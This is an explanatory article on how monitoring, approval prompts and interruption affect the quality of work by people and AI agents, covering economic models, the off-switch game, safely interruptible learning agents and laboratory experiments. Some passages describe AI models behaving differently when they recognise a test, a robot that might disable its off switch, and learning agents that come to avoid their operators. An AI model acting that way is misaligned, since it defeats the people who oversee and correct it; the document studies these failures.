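# How oversight and interruption affect the quality of work by people and AI systems

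## What oversight, interruption and quality mean, and how their effects are measured

Oversight is any arrangement by which someone other than the worker observes, checks, approves or can stop the work. Examples include a foreman supervising a factory floor and a programmer who reads each command an AI system proposes before letting it run. People set up oversight to improve the work or to reduce the harm it does, and often they do not say which. The research is scattered across separate bodies of work. The psychologist Kurt Lewin's students began experiments on interrupted tasks in the 1920s, studies of computerised employee monitoring date from the 1980s, and most studies of AI systems working under human supervision are only a few years old.

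A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process and produce language. Some of these models write intermediate steps before their final answer, and the text of those steps is called a reasoning trace. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or searching the web. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition of an agent that it works with little or no human oversight. That is better read as a description of how people often deploy agents, since the same agent can run with a person approving every command or with nobody watching.

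### Monitoring, approval, interruption and external control

Monitoring means observing work, or the traces it leaves, without necessarily stepping in. The standard everyday example is a supervisor listening to telephone calls. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a call centre that monitors helpline calls for training and quality control in its guidance *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses software to flag suspected bleeding in head scans. A clinical safety officer tracks the software's performance over time to see whether it drifts, but does not correct individual diagnoses. The paper uses this example to distinguish monitoring from intervening, which covers anything from correcting one output to retraining the system.

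When approval is required, work cannot continue until the overseer agrees. A bank clerk, for example, cannot release a large payment until a colleague has countersigned it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar rule as the original default for Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, which stops and asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026 the company changed that default on several paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) now checks each action, and the user sees a request only in some of the cases where the classifier blocks one.

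*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases its taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems on whether a person is inside or outside the chain of causes that leads to a decision. An approver is inside the chain, and the paper reserves the word "oversight" for someone outside it who watches and can step in. Using the word for approvers too does no harm as long as the difference in position stays clear, since work stops when an approver falls asleep but continues when a monitor does.

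An interruption is an event from outside that suspends, redirects or ends a task before it is finished. For example, a colleague might message an accountant who is halfway down a column of figures, or a user might press stop or type a new instruction while an AI agent is halfway through a repair. Research on people uses a slightly different definition. *Interruption science as a research field* (Stangl and Riedl, 2023) takes its definition from an earlier analysis of 247 publications, which found that an interruption must stop the task and that the worker must not have expected it. This definition excludes a scheduled lunch break, but it includes interruptions that start with the worker, such as a sudden urge to check the news, which have no bearing on oversight.

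A machine can be interruptible without being overseen if it has a stop button but nobody is near enough to press it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for AI agents. The EU's AI Act includes interruption in oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state.

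External control is a rule, minimum, instruction or permission that limits what the worker may choose. The ICO gives the example of a server room that only certain employees can enter, using a swipe card. An operator can limit an AI agent in the same way by listing the commands it may run. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code runs unattended, it blocks any action that needs approval unless something like an allow rule already covers it.

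Real arrangements mix these elements. The Christian Science Monitor's *What are the limits on electronic monitoring of workers' behavior?* describes a United Airlines reservations agent whose supervisor listened in to make sure she used key sales phrases and did not spend too long with each customer. The listening was monitoring, and the phrases and time limit were external controls. An approval prompt is more complicated because it interrupts both the AI agent, which waits, and the person, who was probably doing something else.

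### Quantity, quality, compliance and safety

The airline's supervisor checked call length and the use of set phrases. Neither measures whether the passenger got the right ticket. Studies of oversight have the same problem and need to distinguish four outcomes.

Quantity is how much work is produced. Output quality is how correct, complete and fit for purpose the work is. Compliance is doing what a rule or measure requires, whether or not that improves anything else. Safety concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. An AI agent can do well on the first three and badly on safety if it quickly writes correct code in the required format but deletes a database that nobody told it to touch while doing so.

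An invented example shows how far the outcomes can diverge. A boiler manufacturer starts counting the calls each clerk takes on its helpline, and a supervisor starts listening for a set greeting and closing. One clerk's average day changes as follows.

| | Before monitoring | After monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered (quantity) | 40 | 50 |
| Calls that solved the caller's problem (quality) | 36, or 90% | 35, or 70% |
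| Calls with the full script (compliance) | 24, or 60% | 49, or 98% |

The clerk has learned to hurry and recite. A manager who looks only at the top and bottom rows will call the scheme a success, although the firm now handles ten more calls a day and solves one fewer problem. The table leaves out safety because a normal month provides almost no information about it. If one call in 5,000 comes from somebody with a gas leak, a clerk who takes 50 calls a day will get such a call about once every 100 working days, so the daily figures can't show whether hurrying makes the clerk miss the leak.

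Published research often groups different measures of work under the single heading of "performance". Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, sorted the effects examined in three decades of studies under six headings. Five of them (stress, motivation, job satisfaction, trust and commitment) concern the worker's state of mind, and only performance concerns the work. Their example of performance data in a call centre is the number and duration of calls, which are measures of quantity. A study that reports a gain in "performance" may have measured speed, accuracy or a supervisor's rating, so the reader has to check which.

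Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because somebody must still decide how much reduction is enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that no ground truth exists for "safe enough".

### The effect on the worker and the detection of faults

Oversight can change how the worker works, and it can catch faults after the worker has made them. These effects are partly independent. A dummy camera might make a cashier more careful even though it detects nothing, and an inspector might catch every defect but leave the workforce sullen. Whether oversight works therefore depends on both how it affects the worker and how well the overseer detects faults, which are separate questions.

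Reactivity is a change in workers' behaviour caused by being observed. Many writers call it the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric plant in Illinois where researchers studied workers in the 1920s. The change can make work better or worse. One way it can make work worse is crowding out, in which workers lose their own reasons for doing the job well when somebody imposes control or payment. The nearest AI counterpart to reactivity starts from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, which the model may state or researchers may infer. If the model then behaves differently, the test result is a poor guide to its ordinary conduct. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists this among the new difficulties for safety testing.

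Measuring an overseer's performance requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real faults or dangerous actions that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound actions that the overseer blocks or flags. For example, if an AI agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous, an overseer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% blocks 16 of the dangerous commands and lets 4 through. The overseer also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless commands, so about three in four blocked commands are harmless.

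The detection rate and the false alarm rate have to be read together, because an overseer can catch every bad action by blocking everything, or avoid every false alarm by approving everything. Overall accuracy is misleading here, since someone who approves all 1,000 commands without reading them is right 98% of the time. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. The results then depend on how well the overseer can tell bad actions from good ones and how much evidence the overseer wants before acting. If a training course raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, it may only have made people willing to step in on less evidence.

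An overseer can notice a fault and still fail to stop it. In the same framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information reaches the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires authority, skill, willingness and an action that is still feasible in the time left. A low detection rate can come from a failure at any of these points, and better training will not help an overseer whose screen never displayed the fault.

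Two kinds of decline in attention come up repeatedly. Automation complacency is when people check a machine less because it has usually been right. Approval fatigue is when people pay less attention to requests because they must approve so many, most of them harmless. An AI agent that asks often and rarely errs will produce both. Overseeing is itself work, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses, and somebody has to design it as work, so the effects of an arrangement include its effects on the overseer as well as on the worker.

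### What each kind of study can show

A formal model states assumptions mathematically so that the modeller can derive their consequences, such as how the value of a review depends on the two rates and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The modeller can use it to prove that an effect is possible and to find the point at which the effect changes sign. Other evidence is needed to show whether actual workers behave as the model assumes.

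In a randomized experiment, researchers assign workers at random to be watched or not. The two groups then differ in skill and temperament only by chance, so a difference in their work too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the watching. Without random assignment, the comparison is open to selection effects, which are differences that come from who ended up in which group. For example, if a retailer installs cameras in the shops with the most theft, those shops may still have more theft than the others even if the cameras reduce it.

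In a laboratory experiment the researcher controls nearly everything, including which faults exist. For its announcement of the new default, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Because the researchers had planted the danger, they could compute a detection rate, which is almost impossible in ordinary use. But the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. The low stakes could have made them less careful and the evaluation more careful, and the researchers cannot tell from this design which effect was stronger. In experiments on AI models, a researcher can start the same model from the same point many times, with and without an interruption, which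 is impossible with people.

Field experiments use random assignment in a real workplace, with real pay and customers. They are expensive, and most cover one firm. Workers in the unwatched group may hear about the scheme and change their behaviour too, sometimes out of rivalry. A natural experiment uses an outside event instead of random assignment by the researcher, such as a law that takes effect in one region but not in its neighbour. Its conclusions depend on the assumption that nothing else relevant changed at the same time in only one of the two regions.

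Reactivity is a problem for all of these designs. To learn how people work unobserved, a researcher has to measure their work, and measuring is a form of observing. Researchers usually get round this by using records that the firm keeps anyway, or by concealing which behaviour they are studying. Even so, most studies compare more observation with less, rather than with none.

Usage records, the logs that software keeps as people work, cover large numbers of people doing their actual jobs. They record what people did but not why, and the samples are heavily selected. In a second analysis, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 and had a model grade each for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The analysis included only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users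 had also chosen whether to approve commands by hand. If people choose manual approval for their riskiest projects, manual sessions will contain more harm regardless of how well people review the commands. Approval rates from such logs are also hard to interpret, because a high rate could come from a careless overseer or from a careful overseer of an agent that seldom proposes anything dangerous.

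Researchers can use interviews to learn the reasons for people's behavior, which logs don't record. A nurse, for example, can explain why everyone on the ward silences a certain alarm. But interviewees forget things and present themselves favorably, and a few dozen interviews are too few to establish how common a practice is.

Accident reports reconstruct a single failure in more detail than any other source, often minute by minute, but they lack a denominator, the number of comparable occasions on which nothing went wrong. Suppose a trained monitor was on duty during 15 of 20 accidents at chemical plants. If 95% of all shifts have a monitor, accidents were disproportionately common on the few shifts without one, even though most accidents happened with a monitor present. Lists of successes are similarly incomplete because they leave out the failures. Anthropic also describes three harmful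 actions that its classifier stopped inside the company, but a detection rate can't be calculated without knowing how many it missed. For AI systems, the denominator is missing nearly everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks.

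## What formal models predict

### Inspection and the work nobody measures

In the simplest model, a worker dislikes effort, cares only about the expected payoff and knows the odds. Shirking brings a gain g. An inspector catches the shirker with probability p and imposes a penalty F. The worker shirks when g > p·F. If skipping a safety check is worth £20 to a fitter and the penalty is £200, he skips the check whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

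The probability p is the chance of an inspection times the detection rate. If an inspector visits half of all jobs but spots a skipped check only one time in ten, p is 5%, and the fitter shirks. False alarms also weaken the deterrent. If the inspector penalises honest workers with probability q, the fitter shirks when the gain g exceeds (p − q)·F, where F is the penalty. An inspector who punishes honest workers as often as shirkers therefore deters nobody, whatever the size of the penalty.

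The result changes when the firm also chooses how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the firm £10, always finds a skipped check, and saves £200 when it does. The firm has no reason to inspect if nobody shirks, but everybody shirks if it never inspects. In the only stable outcome, fitters skip 5% of checks, so the average inspection saves the £10 it costs, and the firm inspects 10% of jobs, which is just enough to remove the gain from shirking. A heavier penalty lets the firm spend less on inspections but doesn't reduce shirking. If the firm doubles the penalty to £400, it inspects only 5% of jobs, and fitters still skip 5% of checks.

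Economists call the basic effect disciplining. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, present it as the standard result of principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about getting one person to act in another's interest. They add that the theory assumes the worker's own interest in the job is constant or absent. It would count against the theory if work got worse when inspection tightened and penalties stayed the same, or if workers kept up their standards even though they knew nobody would check.

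Most jobs involve several tasks, and an inspector can usually measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among tasks. In the version most relevant here, the tasks draw on the same attention, so an extra hour on one makes an hour on another more burdensome. The worker will also do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, without a bonus, and will split that time as the employer asks. Observation enters the model only through pay, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who watches but never acts on what she sees.

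An invented pump factory illustrates the mechanism. An assembler builds five pumps an hour. If she never checks the seals, 60% of the pumps are sound, and each hour of checking adds ten percentage points, up to 100%. A sound pump earns the firm £20 and a leaking one costs it £40. She will work eight hours for her ordinary wage. The firm can count the pumps, but at first it cannot tell how long she spends checking seals.

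| | Fixed wage only | £2 per pump | £2 per pump and £10 per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours assembling | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Hours checking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pumps built | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Leaking pumps | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Firm's gain after bonuses | £400 | −£270 | £410 |

Under the bonus for pumps, an hour of assembly adds £10 to her pay, and an hour of checking adds nothing. She stops checking and stays for a ninth hour. Output more than doubles, but the firm loses money. The last column assumes that the firm can log the checking. Both tasks then pay the same per hour, so she is again willing to divide her time as the foreman asks. The bonus brings in a little more than it costs.

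Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if one task is essential and nobody can measure it, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the measurable task is valuable and the worker doesn't mind risk. Any bonus would pull all effort away from the essential task. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives on competing tasks should be. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people or restrict what else the worker may do. External control substitutes for measurement in this model, so firms should rely on it more when the work is harder to judge.

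The paper's supporting evidence concerns how firms write contracts. In the electronics industry, the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents was difficulty in measuring each person's sales. This fits the model but doesn't show that quality falls when firms reward quantity. A direct test would reward a measured task and check whether work on an unmeasured one gets worse. Researchers would have to establish beforehand that the tasks compete, because the model makes the opposite prediction when doing one makes the other easier. For example, drilling spelling may make essay-writing easier to teach, in which case rewarding spelling scores would help both. If researchers decided whether the tasks competed only after seeing the results, they could make either result fit the model.

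### Control that signals distrust or bad news

In both these models, inspection affects the worker only through pay and penalties. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argued that workers who feel they have an unwritten understanding with their employer take tighter monitoring as a sign of distrust and reduce their effort. He expected this effect to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring where the relationship is personal, and the reverse where it is abstract, as in a competitive market.

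Frey and Jegen put the two effects into one equation. The worker chooses the level of performance at which a little more would cost as much as it brings. In plainer symbols than theirs, one more unit of control changes performance by

(D − M) / K

D, the disciplining effect, is how much the extra control lowers the cost of performing well relative to shirking. M is how much it reduces the worker's own benefit from performing well. K is always positive, because extra effort gets more costly and less rewarding as performance rises. Control therefore improves the work when D exceeds M and harms it when D is smaller. M can also be negative, meaning that control increases the worker's own benefit from performing well. The authors expect this when people experience an intervention as supportive because it preserves or increases their self-esteem and freedom of action. They expect crowding out,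 where M is positive, when people experience the intervention as controlling.

The equation alone can fit any result with a suitable M, but the surrounding theory can be tested. It implies that control causes no crowding out on dull tasks, because the worker had no interest in them to lose. It also implies that the damage stops once control has eliminated a worker's own motivation, after which more control raises effort again. Light but irritating control could therefore do worse than either no control or strict control. Laboratory experiments have tested several of these predictions.

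Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, reach similar conclusions with a fully rational worker whose tastes never change. Their key assumption is that the employer knows something the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant the task is. The worker has only a hint, from friends or from a few days on the job. An employer who knows that the task is unpleasant expects the worker's hint to be discouraging, and so offers a larger bonus. The worker understands this, and takes a large bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

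Suppose a clerk values finishing a job at 5 and, with no bonus, estimates its unpleasantness at 4. She does it, for a net gain of 1. If the employer offers a bonus of 3, she raises her estimate to 6. She still does the job, since her net gain is 5 + 3 − 6 = 2. If the employer later withdraws the bonus, her net gain would be 5 − 6 = −1, so she refuses a job she would have done without a bonus before. Bénabou and Tirole prove the general result that, in equilibrium, bonuses increase effort while they last but lower the worker's opinion of the task.

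They work this out in detail for rewards, but their general framework also covers surveillance and delegation. If a worker's ability matters more to profits when she makes her own decisions than when she is closely watched, employers will delegate to the people they rate highly, and a worker who is closely monitored will infer that her employer doesn't rate her. They also consider punishment when monitoring works only some of the time. The threat deters the worker when she expects to get caught. When she doesn't, she is left with only the bad news the threat conveys, like a teenager who finds smoking more tempting because of a strict ban and knows that his parents are away. Patchy monitoring could therefore do more harm than no monitoring at the times when nobody is watching.

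This mechanism works only if employers know something workers don't, and impose more control when that information is unfavourable. The effect should therefore be small in standardised jobs that workers know well. The mechanism also produces a selection effect in field studies, because employers offer the strongest incentives to the people least likely to work without them. Incentives can therefore be correlated with poor performance even where they improve it.

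Assigning supervisors by lottery would help separate the two accounts. If workers know the assignment was random, having a supervisor gives them no information about themselves or the task, so Bénabou and Tirole's mechanism should disappear. Workers who resent the loss of freedom itself, as in Frey's account, should still reduce their effort.

### The value of a veto

Besides influencing what a worker chooses to do, an overseer can stop a bad action that a well-meaning worker proposes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would benefit from letting a human keep that power. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U, only a probability distribution over it. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or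 defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

A rational human in this game allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The expected value of deferring is therefore at least as high as that of acting at once, which yields U, or of not acting, which yields 0. It is higher than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

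Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while deferring to the human is worth 6, because the human stops the action whenever it is bad. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring 9.5. The advantage of deferring therefore shrinks from 4 to 0.5, and it disappears when the robot is certain.

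If the human catches only 80% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.6 for the unsure robot, still more than the 2 from acting at once. For the confident robot, deferring is worth 8.45, less than the 9 from acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general condition for when a robot should defer to a human, assuming its beliefs about the action's value, U, follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is σ²·s − |μ|·k, where s measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and k is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot therefore gains more from deferring when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, and less when it has a strong prior view that the human often overrides. They give the example of a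 self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch because the goal is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. In the original off-switch paper's simulations, however, exaggerated uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose among.

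The theorem assumes that the robot's goal is already the human's good. An AI system with some other goal gets no benefit from the human's veto, so the proof gives it no reason to accept one. The theorem also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. If there is another source, the robot might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If a system built to be properly uncertain still bypassed a competent overseer, that would count against the practical claim, though the experimenter would first have to rule out a different goal and another source of information as explanations.

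### When a review pays for itself

In the off-switch game the human's attention is free. The following formula, which is this report's own arithmetic and not a published result, adds a price for it. Let h be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, d the detection rate, L the loss from a harmful action, f the false alarm rate, B the benefit of a sound action and c the cost of one review. Without review, an average action is worth (1 − h)·B − h·L. With review it is worth (1 − h)·(1 − f)·B − h·(1 − d)·L − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that review pays when

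h·d·L > (1 − h)·f·B + c

The left side is the harm prevented, and the right side is the good work blocked plus the reviewer's time. The formula counts a blocked action as lost, so it overstates the loss from a false alarm if the worker can explain and try again.

Return to the AI agent that proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous, and the overseer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Let a dangerous command cost £100, a sound one bring £4 and a review cost 50p. Each review then prevents £1.60 of expected harm and costs about 70p, for a net gain of roughly £900 over the whole batch. Two changes would wipe out that gain:

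- A safer agent: below about 9 dangerous commands in 1,000, reviewing every command costs more than it saves.
- A tired overseer: with 20 dangerous commands, review stops paying once the detection rate falls below about 35%.

Automation complacency is likely to make these changes occur together. Experiments on people who oversee machines have measured d, and the formula is only as accurate as those measurements.

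Selective review does better here. Suppose 100 of the commands can delete files or send data, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. Reviewing only those 100 gains about £1,370, while reviewing the other 900 loses about £470. But if one of the two remaining dangerous commands could destroy a company's records, L for that group would be far more than £100, and reviewing the group could be worthwhile even though reviewers would almost never find anything.

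The formula also assumes that h stays fixed, which the earlier models give reason to doubt. Workers who expect an inspection may take more care, which prevents some harm before the review takes place. Workers who feel distrusted, or who count on the reviewer to catch their mistakes, may take less care. Anyone who estimates h from unreviewed work has to measure it again after introducing reviews.

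### Interruption as training data

An AI system that learns while people supervise it may also learn from their interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner specified the rewards correctly and wanted the outside work done most.

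The proposed remedy has two parts. First, the interruption must temporarily take over the robot's choice of action, so that it doesn't look to the robot like a fact about the world, such as that boxes vanish in the yard. Second, the learning rule must ignore what the robot did while somebody else was choosing its actions.

Some learning rules already do this. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. After every step, they update the entry for the action just taken, using the reward received plus the value of what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, even if an operator forced it.

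Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, and that Sarsa is not. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor where its best next action is worth 1, but half the time an operator forces it to stop there, which is worth 0. If we ignore the small discount on later rewards, Q-learning assigns a value of 1 to entering the corridor, and Sarsa assigns 0.5. If another route is worth 0.6, the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the corridor, and therefore the operator. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

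The proof assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the robot can't undo. It also assumes that the robot keeps trying every action, which constant interruption would prevent. A press of the stop button therefore takes effect only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1 as training goes on, so the button sometimes does nothing early in training. The guarantee applies only in the long run and sets no limit on the bias after a given number of interruptions.

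An experiment that met these conditions would refute the prediction if a Q-learning agent still avoided its operator or a Sarsa agent did not. "Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. Much of the reinforcement learning now applied to language models uses these methods, so the theorem gives little assurance about those models.

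A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to leave its work in a state that someone can safely abandon. Orseau and Armstrong note that a robot should instead prepare for a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m., and that this may need a completely different solution. Their approach also differs from the off-switch game in how the robot treats a stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat it as evidence that the action was bad, while Orseau and Armstrong keep it out of what the robot learns. Each approach is right for some interruptions. A stop because of rain isn't evidence about whether carrying boxes is a good idea, but an operator who stops a robot from crushing a box is correcting it. A learning rule that discards both kinds of stop loses that correction.

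## Laboratory experiments on people who are watched or controlled

### A required minimum

Frey's claim that workers see being controlled as a sign of distrust is hard to test inside a firm, because managers choose whom to control. Falk and Kosfeld (*The Hidden Costs of Control*, 2006) tested it with a game between two strangers. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points, and the other, the principal, starts with none. The agent may hand over any number of points and the principal receives double, so an agent who gives 40 leaves both players with 80. Giving represents effort, because the agent loses points and the principal gains more than the agent loses. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group.

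A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected only selfish agents would always impose the minimum. But only 26% of principals imposed a minimum of 5 points, 29% a minimum of 10 and 48% a minimum of 20. Principals earned more by leaving the agent free at the two lower levels. With a minimum of 5, agents gave an average of 25.1 points when free and 12.2 when controlled, so control roughly halved the principal's earnings. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, they did not differ significantly. Each agent had named an amount for both cases before learning what the principal chose, so the averages compare the same people with and without control.

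A minimum raises what selfish agents give but may lower what everyone else gives, which is the hidden cost in the paper's title. Suppose two of ten agents are selfish and would give nothing without a minimum, while the other eight would freely give 30 points each. A minimum of 5 brings in 10 extra points from the two selfish agents, but the principal is worse off if the other eight each give over 1.25 points less. A minimum of 20 brings in 40 extra points, so the principal is worse off only if the other eight each give over 5 points less.

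When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they perceived control, most of those who had reduced their transfers described it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Another version of the game, in which the rules fixed a minimum of 10 and the principal had no say, helps to separate these two complaints. Agents gave significantly more in this version than when a principal had imposed the same minimum, although their freedom was equally limited. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the principal's decision to impose the limit. Bénabou and Tirole's mechanism, in which control conveys bad news about the task, can explain little of this effect because the agent already knows what every point costs.

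### How far the result holds

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students in total. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist. But the costs were usually too small to outweigh what the minimum gained from selfish agents, so control did not significantly reduce the total. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and records its outcome as mixed.

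A later preregistered experiment, in which the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, did find a net loss from control. De Chiara, Engl and colleagues (2022), in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, had 197 participants, mostly students in Fribourg and Bern, play an extended version of the game with a minimum of 5. Uncontrolled workers gave 29.8 points on average, and controlled workers gave 22.4 or 24.3, depending on who controlled them. About a fifth of workers gave less than 5 when uncontrolled, so the minimum raised what the least generous gave, but the other workers reduced their giving by more than that gain.

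Experiments have established reasonably well that some people give less when someone chooses to control them. Whether the total falls depends on how many people in the group are selfish, how strict the minimum is, and other differences between groups of participants that nobody has identified. A minimum of 5 out of 120 is about the least useful control a principal could have. De Chiara and colleagues chose it deliberately because they were more interested in the adverse reaction than in whether control benefits the principal.

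In experiments summarised by De Chiara and colleagues, people reacted less badly to control when they saw it as a legitimate guard against selfishness or theft, or when a third party with nothing to gain imposed it. This is consistent with the results from the version of Falk and Kosfeld's game in which the rules set the minimum.

### Stricter monitoring and personal ties

*Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2008) reports experiments in which principals could pay to monitor their agents, rather than set a minimum that agents could not go below. Many principals paid for monitoring, and it made most agents work harder, as standard economic theory predicts. There was also some evidence that monitoring crowded out effort, but only above a certain level of monitoring.

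That order is the reverse of what Frey and Jegen's account suggests, in which light control lowers effort and strict control eventually raises it again. Falk and Kosfeld's results seem closer to that account, since the loss shrank as the minimum rose from 5 to 20. But controlled agents can't give less than the minimum, so raising it automatically limits how far the average can fall, and the smaller loss isn't evidence that stricter control restores motivation. Neither experiment supports a general rule about how much control is too much.

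Dickinson and Villeval also found that crowding out depended on a personal link between principal and agent and on concern about how the proceeds were shared. In De Chiara and colleagues' summary of that work, people reacted worse to control when they were less anonymous to each other and dealt with each other repeatedly, as Frey had predicted. De Chiara and colleagues also cite a comparison in which laboratory participants were more averse to control than participants playing the same kind of game over the internet.

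Their own experiment tested whether distance within an organisation has a similar effect when everybody is anonymous. Each organisation had a chief executive, two supervisors and two workers. For every point a worker gave, the supervisor received two and the chief executive one. The chief executive could impose the minimum on both workers or leave the decision to each supervisor. Workers gave 24.3 points when the chief executive controlled them and 22.4 when their own supervisor did.

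The evidence for this 1.9-point difference is much weaker than the evidence for the overall drop under control. Of the 197 participants, 43 gave more under the chief executive's control than under the supervisor's, 31 gave less and 123 gave the same. The preregistered test gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) of 0.022 or 0.096, depending on how the researchers treated ties. A different test, which they decided afterwards was more suitable, gave 0.033. Workers may also have given more under the chief executive's control because withholding a point to punish the chief executive takes two points from a supervisor who did nothing wrong. De Chiara and colleagues list this among several possible causes and do not try to separate them.

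### Being watched on easy and hard tasks

Older experiments tested the effect of someone merely being present, without the limits or penalties that the principal imposes in these games. Robert Zajonc (1965), in *Social Facilitation*, tried to explain why an audience had improved performance in some studies and worsened it in others. He proposed that the presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens whatever response comes most readily. On this account, an audience helps an experienced typist, whose first response is usually the right key, but hinders a beginner, whose first response is often wrong.

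Zajonc and his colleagues later reported the same pattern in cockroaches, which ran a straight track faster and a maze more slowly when other cockroaches were present. This was useful evidence because cockroaches presumably don't worry about their reputation. But Halfmann, Bredehöft and Häusser (2020) ran a preregistered replication, *Replicating Roaches*, and did not find that cockroaches ran the straight track faster when others were present.

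Bond and Titus (1983) combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants in a meta-analysis. The presence of others made people faster at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. It also made people slightly more accurate at simple tasks, though this gain could disappear if enough studies with null results had gone unpublished.

All of these effects were small. The presence of others accounted for between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance, or a gap of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations between watched and unwatched people. At the top of that range, the average person doing a hard task in front of others would do worse than about 64 in 100 people doing it alone. With no effect, that figure would be 50. Some older experiments may understate the gap because the experimenter stayed in the room during the "alone" condition.

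In *The Effect of Mere Presence on Social Facilitation*, Hazel Markus (1978) secretly timed participants as they changed clothes for what they thought was an upcoming experiment. When another person was in the room, they were quicker with their own shoes and slower with unfamiliar clothes, even if that person had his back turned and was busy with something else. Bond and Titus likewise found that the size of the effect of another person's presence depended surprisingly little on whether people had reason to fear being judged. Some of the apparent effect of oversight may therefore come from simply having someone else present.

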